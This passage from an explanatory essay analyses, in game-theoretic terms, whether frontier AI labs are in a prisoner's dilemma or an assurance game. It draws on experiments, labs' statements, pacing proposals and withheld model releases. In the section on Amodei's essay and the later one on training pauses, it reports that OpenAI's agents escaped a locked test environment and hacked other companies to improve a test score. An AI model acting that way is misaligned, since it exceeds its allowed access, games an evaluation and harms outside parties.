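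Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they warn against interpreting them causally, because each move depends on all of both players' earlier moves. The measured factors also explain only a small part of what people did. Still, a player who thought that unsafe development was best whatever the rival did would have no reason to copy the rival's last move. The pattern looks much more like conditional restraint, which is also common in laboratory games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

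### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Han and Domingos joined a larger group that had language models play the same game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy et al., 2026) compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds. The models' share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 56 per cent for the humans.

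The models also reacted to different things. The rival's last move best predicted what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 did. The gap between the players was a better predictor for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk was a better predictor for two of the Gemini models. People varied far more among themselves than the copies of any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the humans, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

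A model can choose a move without understanding the game, so Pham and colleagues separately tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 per cent. They did not run this full test on the seven models in the comparison, and they describe their findings as exploratory. Treating any of these percentages as a measure of how safe a model is, or of how it would advise a company, would be rash.

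A change of wording could affect a model's choices more than the rules did. In races with three to five players, Pham and colleagues sometimes told GPT-5-nano what kind of executive ran its company. When it was in the lead, it chose unsafe development 6 per cent of the time under a very cautious executive and 63 per cent of the time under one who liked risk, although the payoffs in points were the same.

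### Payoffs that the players did not choose

The researchers set the payoffs in these experiments. Domingos and Han put T above R in every round before anyone had played. Their results are evidence about what people do when they are given that ranking, but they cannot show that the head of a frontier lab has it.

Even in the experiment, points did not fully measure people's preferences. Safe development always earned less within the round, but people chose it more than a third of the time. Some were probably thinking of the setback or hoping that their rival would follow, and others may have disliked pressing a button marked "unsafe". We cannot use the points to distinguish these motives. The gap between payoffs and preferences could be much wider for a lab, because a participant who lost the race missed a £2 prize, while a lab's leaders may care about their company, their reputation, their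 country and their own survival.

Fudenberg and Koh's α and β are likewise assumptions about how profits respond to capability. Estimating α and β from real companies' data would improve them, but they would still describe a firm that cares only about profit. A better test of a lab's own ranking of the outcomes would be a case where a rival had visibly slowed down and the lab had to decide whether to do the same.

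## What labs' words and conduct show about their ranking

A frontier lab that races against rivals who are also racing shows only that it would rather race than be left behind (P > S). It would do this in a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game or a deadlock. An observer could learn whether the lab prefers racing alone to mutual restraint only by seeing what it did when its rivals had verifiably held back and nobody would punish it for racing. The table assumes that the lab knows what its rivals are doing and acts on its own preferences.

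| What the lab does | What it prefers | Games this fits |
|---|---|---|
| Races while its rivals race | P > S | Prisoner's dilemma, assurance game, deadlock |
| Holds back while its rivals race | S > P | Chicken, harmony |
| Races while its rivals verifiably hold back | T > R | Prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, chicken |
| Holds back when its rivals verifiably do | R > T | Assurance game, harmony |
| Supports a rule that would make everyone hold back, itself included | R > P | All of these except deadlock |
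| Opposes such a rule, though sure that everyone would obey it | P > R | Deadlock |

A lab that holds back when its rivals do may just fear how they would respond if it raced. Its conduct therefore shows how it ranks outcomes over the whole relationship, not in a single round. A lab also usually doesn't know whether its rivals are holding back. If it races without knowing, an observer learns very little about its ranking, because a lab in an assurance game would also race if it doubted its rivals enough.

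Labs' statements are even harder to interpret. In all five games, a player does better when the other side holds back, whatever the player itself does. Every lab therefore has a reason to urge its rivals to slow down, even a lab that would race past them if they did. A lab's offer to accept limits on itself is better evidence of its ranking, especially if it would keep to them without being forced.

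### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SmarterX reported that its one request is for the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories.

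*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a way to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", and the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI took a similar position in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which expected that AI might some day advance so fast that "the world will need to pace" it.

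Someone with any of the rankings in the table could sign such a letter. Even a person who thinks a race is better than mutual restraint today might want a way to slow down later, so the letter doesn't rule out deadlock. The signatories also didn't promise that their employers would hold back, either alone or if others did. The letter is better evidence that people inside the labs think the means for a coordinated slowdown don't yet exist.

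### What Amodei offered to do alone

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that an incident at OpenAI had shown how badly a group of AI agents could behave. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

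He proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only the first without waiting for anyone else. It would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the same kind of access to the company that employees have. The second step, which included limits on the speed of progress, was for companies in democratic countries to coordinate with government support. The third was to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. So Anthropic did not offer to slow down on its own.

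Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This clearly implies that a company slowing down alone would sacrifice some of that advantage. He applies the same reasoning to China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his warning that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because after that Chinese projects would overtake them. Both statements are about the danger of holding back while others race, which is also present in an assurance game.

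His view of mutual restraint seems to have changed as models improved. He thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On this account, mutual restraint (R) used to be worth little or no more than a race, and is now worth a great deal.

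In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and suggested that the government be able to block training or releases.

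A 90-day wait could slow a lab considerably. If a lab takes six months to get from one model to the next and makes no progress during the wait, each step takes nine months and the pace falls by a third. A lab that can do other useful work during the wait will lose less time.

Amodei says that Anthropic has voluntarily taken first steps towards following these principles. He also makes a much stronger promise. He believes that AI can be built safely, but says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That would mean stopping without any assurance that rivals would too, which makes sense only if S is above P. But the promise takes effect only if Anthropic's leaders lose a belief on which the whole company depends, so it requires no restraint for now.

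He also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build it first. If restraint means a pause, his ranking is therefore close to deadlock, although the second reason applies only if some rivals would not pause. If restraint means a slower pace, he clearly prefers it to a race.

### Altman, Musk and Hassabis

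The heads of the other labs answered Amodei within hours. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes the reply by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Altman also promised to let in independent evaluators, another promise to accept outside monitoring.

Altman seemed to go further in other remarks. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he welcomed a federal framework for safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. He sounded willing to act alone on safety, but that does not mean OpenAI would slow down alone, because a company can do more safety work while developing new models as fast as ever.

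Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction, though "the details need working through". Berkowitz notes that the labs still had to agree on what "slow" means. In their posts, neither man committed to holding back alone or gave a condition under which he would.

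By December the calls for limits had become more specific. AIAIAI.FYI reported that OpenAI's leaders said labs should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. Such a rule would restrain OpenAI as well as its rivals, so if they meant it, they prefer this kind of mutual restraint to a race. It is much less clear what they would do without the rule.

### Why a lab in either game would ask for rules

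In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a penalty of more than 2 for racing would raise both labs' payoffs from 2 to 3. So each lab can sincerely ask for such a penalty and still intend to race without one, even if its rival has already slowed down.

Labs in an assurance game have even more reason to ask for a rule, because mutual restraint is their best outcome. But they need the rule only because they don't trust each other, so good monitoring could be enough, though it would change nothing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

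Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, because bank supervisors are backed by a government that can impose serious penalties, while METR cannot punish anybody. The objection is strong if the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they are in an assurance game, an evaluator who could reliably tell each lab that the others had slowed down might achieve a lot without any power to punish.

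The labs' interest in coordination is also slightly easier to explain in an assurance game. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Two labs in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would gain nothing from permission to make an agreement without enforcement, because both would break it. But labs deal with each other repeatedly, and Amodei has since asked for legislation as well, so this is only weak evidence.

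Axios called the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma in July. In December, the journalists VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the builders "don't trust themselves, or each other" to control AI in an open race, which sounds more like an assurance game.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, committing to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast they may develop AI, so Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed.

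A company could sign such an accord whatever its ranking of the outcomes. Even a company in deadlock, which would rather race than have everyone slow down, gives up little by accepting audits that leave it free to race. By signing, the companies showed that they will accept some outside inspection if their competitors do too. Anthropic had already offered more than that on its own, and Amodei reports that it has begun working with embedded evaluators.

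The accord would be much more informative if the auditors also checked speed. Earlier in September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) had asked the labs to negotiate and set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, without waiting for governments. Third parties would be able to verify it, so each lab would know whether its competitors had slowed down. If one sped up anyway because it wanted the lead, and not because it feared cheating, that would be good evidence of T > R. If they all kept to the framework for a long time without penalties, R > T would become much more plausible, at least over the whole relationship.

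### Withheld releases

Labs have sometimes held back finished models while their competitors carried on. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software, because the model was so good at hacking. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

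In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the company shelved it after safety tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Neither company waited for a rival to do the same. Each apparently preferred to hold back in this way for a month or two rather than carry on, even though the race continued. That is evidence against the idea that labs will accept any danger to avoid losing ground. But companies also have ordinary business reasons not to sell a model that deceives its users or helps them break into computers, since customers might leave or victims might sue. A careful company with no interest in mutual restraint could have made both decisions.

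Withholding a model also doesn't necessarily slow development. A lab that released nothing for a year but kept training would be limiting its customers' access while still racing its competitors. It could use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for the next one, and its rivals may not know how far ahead it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Amodei's proposed wait, by contrast, would restrict what a company does with a new model internally.

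OpenAI came closer to restraint in development after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, Axios reported. If its rivals kept training, OpenAI chose S over P for as long as the pause lasted. But it had its own reason to pause, since it had just lost control of its agents and urgently needed to find out how. The pause shows that OpenAI will stop for a danger it can see in its own systems, but not whether it would stop because a competitor had. It was also a poor test of how competitors would respond to restraint, since a short interruption for repairs gave them little reason to expect the restraint to last.

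### Safety frameworks and careless rivals

Labs have also written down what they may do if a competitor is less careful. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

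Anthropic reserved a similar right in the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in 2025. If a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its contribution to the total risk would then be small. This reasoning is close to Tan's cancellation effect.

Both clauses concern P and S, since they apply when a rival is already taking the risk. Neither company reserved the right to relax its safeguards if its rivals were careful. That is what one would expect in an assurance game. But a company that planned to exploit its rivals' caution would be unlikely to publish the plan, so the wording shows very little about T and R. The clauses also cover safeguards on dangerous models, not the speed of development in general.

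### Cheap talk

In game theory, cheap talk is a message that does not bind the sender or directly affect the sender's payoff. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) criticizes Musk's three words of agreement as cheap talk. Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, then launched xAI later that year. President Trump rejected the pacing proposal almost immediately and called the idea behind it a "sick conspiracy". Grech found that by 17 September neither Musk nor Altman had publicly defended the proposal against him.

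Musk's record is a good reason to give his words little weight. Altman's case is more mixed. He said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The delay is harder to dismiss than a social media post because postponing a share offering can be very expensive. But a company might also delay for financial reasons, and the decision did not commit OpenAI to train its models more slowly. OpenAI's leaders were silent after Trump's attack but returned to the subject in December.

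Karpf points out that Amodei was worried about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's first sale of shares to the public. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but adds that at other times it does not.

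A sacrifice for safety may not show that a lab prefers mutual restraint. Amodei hopes to create a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts careful practices and others copy them. He gives the example of recruits who choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices and say so to the companies they turn down, which then become more interested in that practice. But he admits that this works better when the company is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same.

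This strategy gives a conscientious lab its own reason to value T. If its leaders believe the world is safer when they are ahead, they may want a lead even over competitors who have slowed down. Or they might think a lead would be unnecessary once everyone was verifiably careful. Both views are compatible with a sincere concern for safety, so even proof that Amodei means what he says would not settle how he ranks T and R.

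### Regulatory capture

Other critics accept that the labs want rules but think they want them to protect themselves. David Sacks chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, and was the White House's AI czar until March 2026. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. If they did not slow down voluntarily, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means companies bending regulation to serve their own interests. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks also accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", and that he preferred to rely on product liability.

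Sacks's proposed test cannot be used to distinguish cynical labs from sincere ones if it requires each to slow down alone, because a lab in an assurance game will also refuse as long as it expects its rivals to race. His suggestion that the labs agree among themselves is a better test. If two labs could check each other's progress and were legally free to make an agreement, their failure to make one would be evidence against R > T. But Sacks also opposes the antitrust waiver that might give them that freedom, and an agreement between two American companies would not bind Google, Musk's company or anyone in China.

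Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) says companies may want rules to "cement their market position and block new competitors". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". Karpf notes in a second article that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A company in the lead has reason to favor a slowdown that preserves everyone's position.

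These motives matter for deciding how far to trust the labs to write the rules, but much less for the ranking, because a company that prefers mutual restraint in order to protect its profits still prefers it. A company with a comfortable enough lead may even prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Critics could instead show that the companies want something else, such as rules that keep newcomers out while the signatories carry on as before. The existing companies would then still be racing, with fewer competitors and none of the safety benefits of R.

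The details of Amodei's proposal make regulatory capture a less complete explanation for it. He wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he says that obeying it should not protect companies from being sued for harm. Companies seeking protection would more naturally ask for a single national rule and immunity from lawsuits. His proposed speed limits would also restrict the most advanced companies first. He could still have a commercial motive, since large companies can afford auditors more easily than small ones. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that his proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

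Amodei agrees with Sacks that liability is useful but does not think it is enough. The government's position in September left the labs with little besides liability. Sacks called the fears about AI "a panic" and left safety to the developers (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that House Speaker Mike Johnson also described safety as the companies' responsibility.

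### Executives, investors and staff

The people who influence a lab may rank the outcomes differently from one another. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" worked at nearly a dozen companies, and some staff are far more worried than the letter suggests. Martin describes a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who warned in September that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, echoed the warning. Such people do not decide how fast a company trains its models, but they can resign or choose a more careful employer, which lowers the company's payoff from racing. The signatories may not be typical, because employees who were content with the race had no reason to sign a letter about slowing it.

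Investors probably care more about profits. The fall in AI stocks after the labs' leaders called for a slowdown is slight evidence against the theory that the leaders were forming a cartel. A successful cartel should raise its members' profits, which investors would normally welcome. But OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet publicly traded, and many of the companies that were, such as chip makers, earn money from the race. Their shareholders may well prefer a race to mutual restraint even if the labs' shareholders do not.

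Some investors might welcome a slower race. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions to build the largest and most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. If customers are satisfied with cheaper models, a lab could save a lot of money by slowing down along with its competitors. It might then prefer mutual restraint to racing alone for purely commercial reasons, because even winning the race would cost more than it earned.

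When these groups disagree, a lab's conduct shows the ranking of whoever made the decision. A safety team may be able to stop a release but have no say over the next training run. A chief executive may be able to delay a share offering but not to give up the computing power that investors have paid for. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed in safe AI, but he could keep that promise only if he, or people who agreed with him, still had the power to overrule everyone who wanted to go on.
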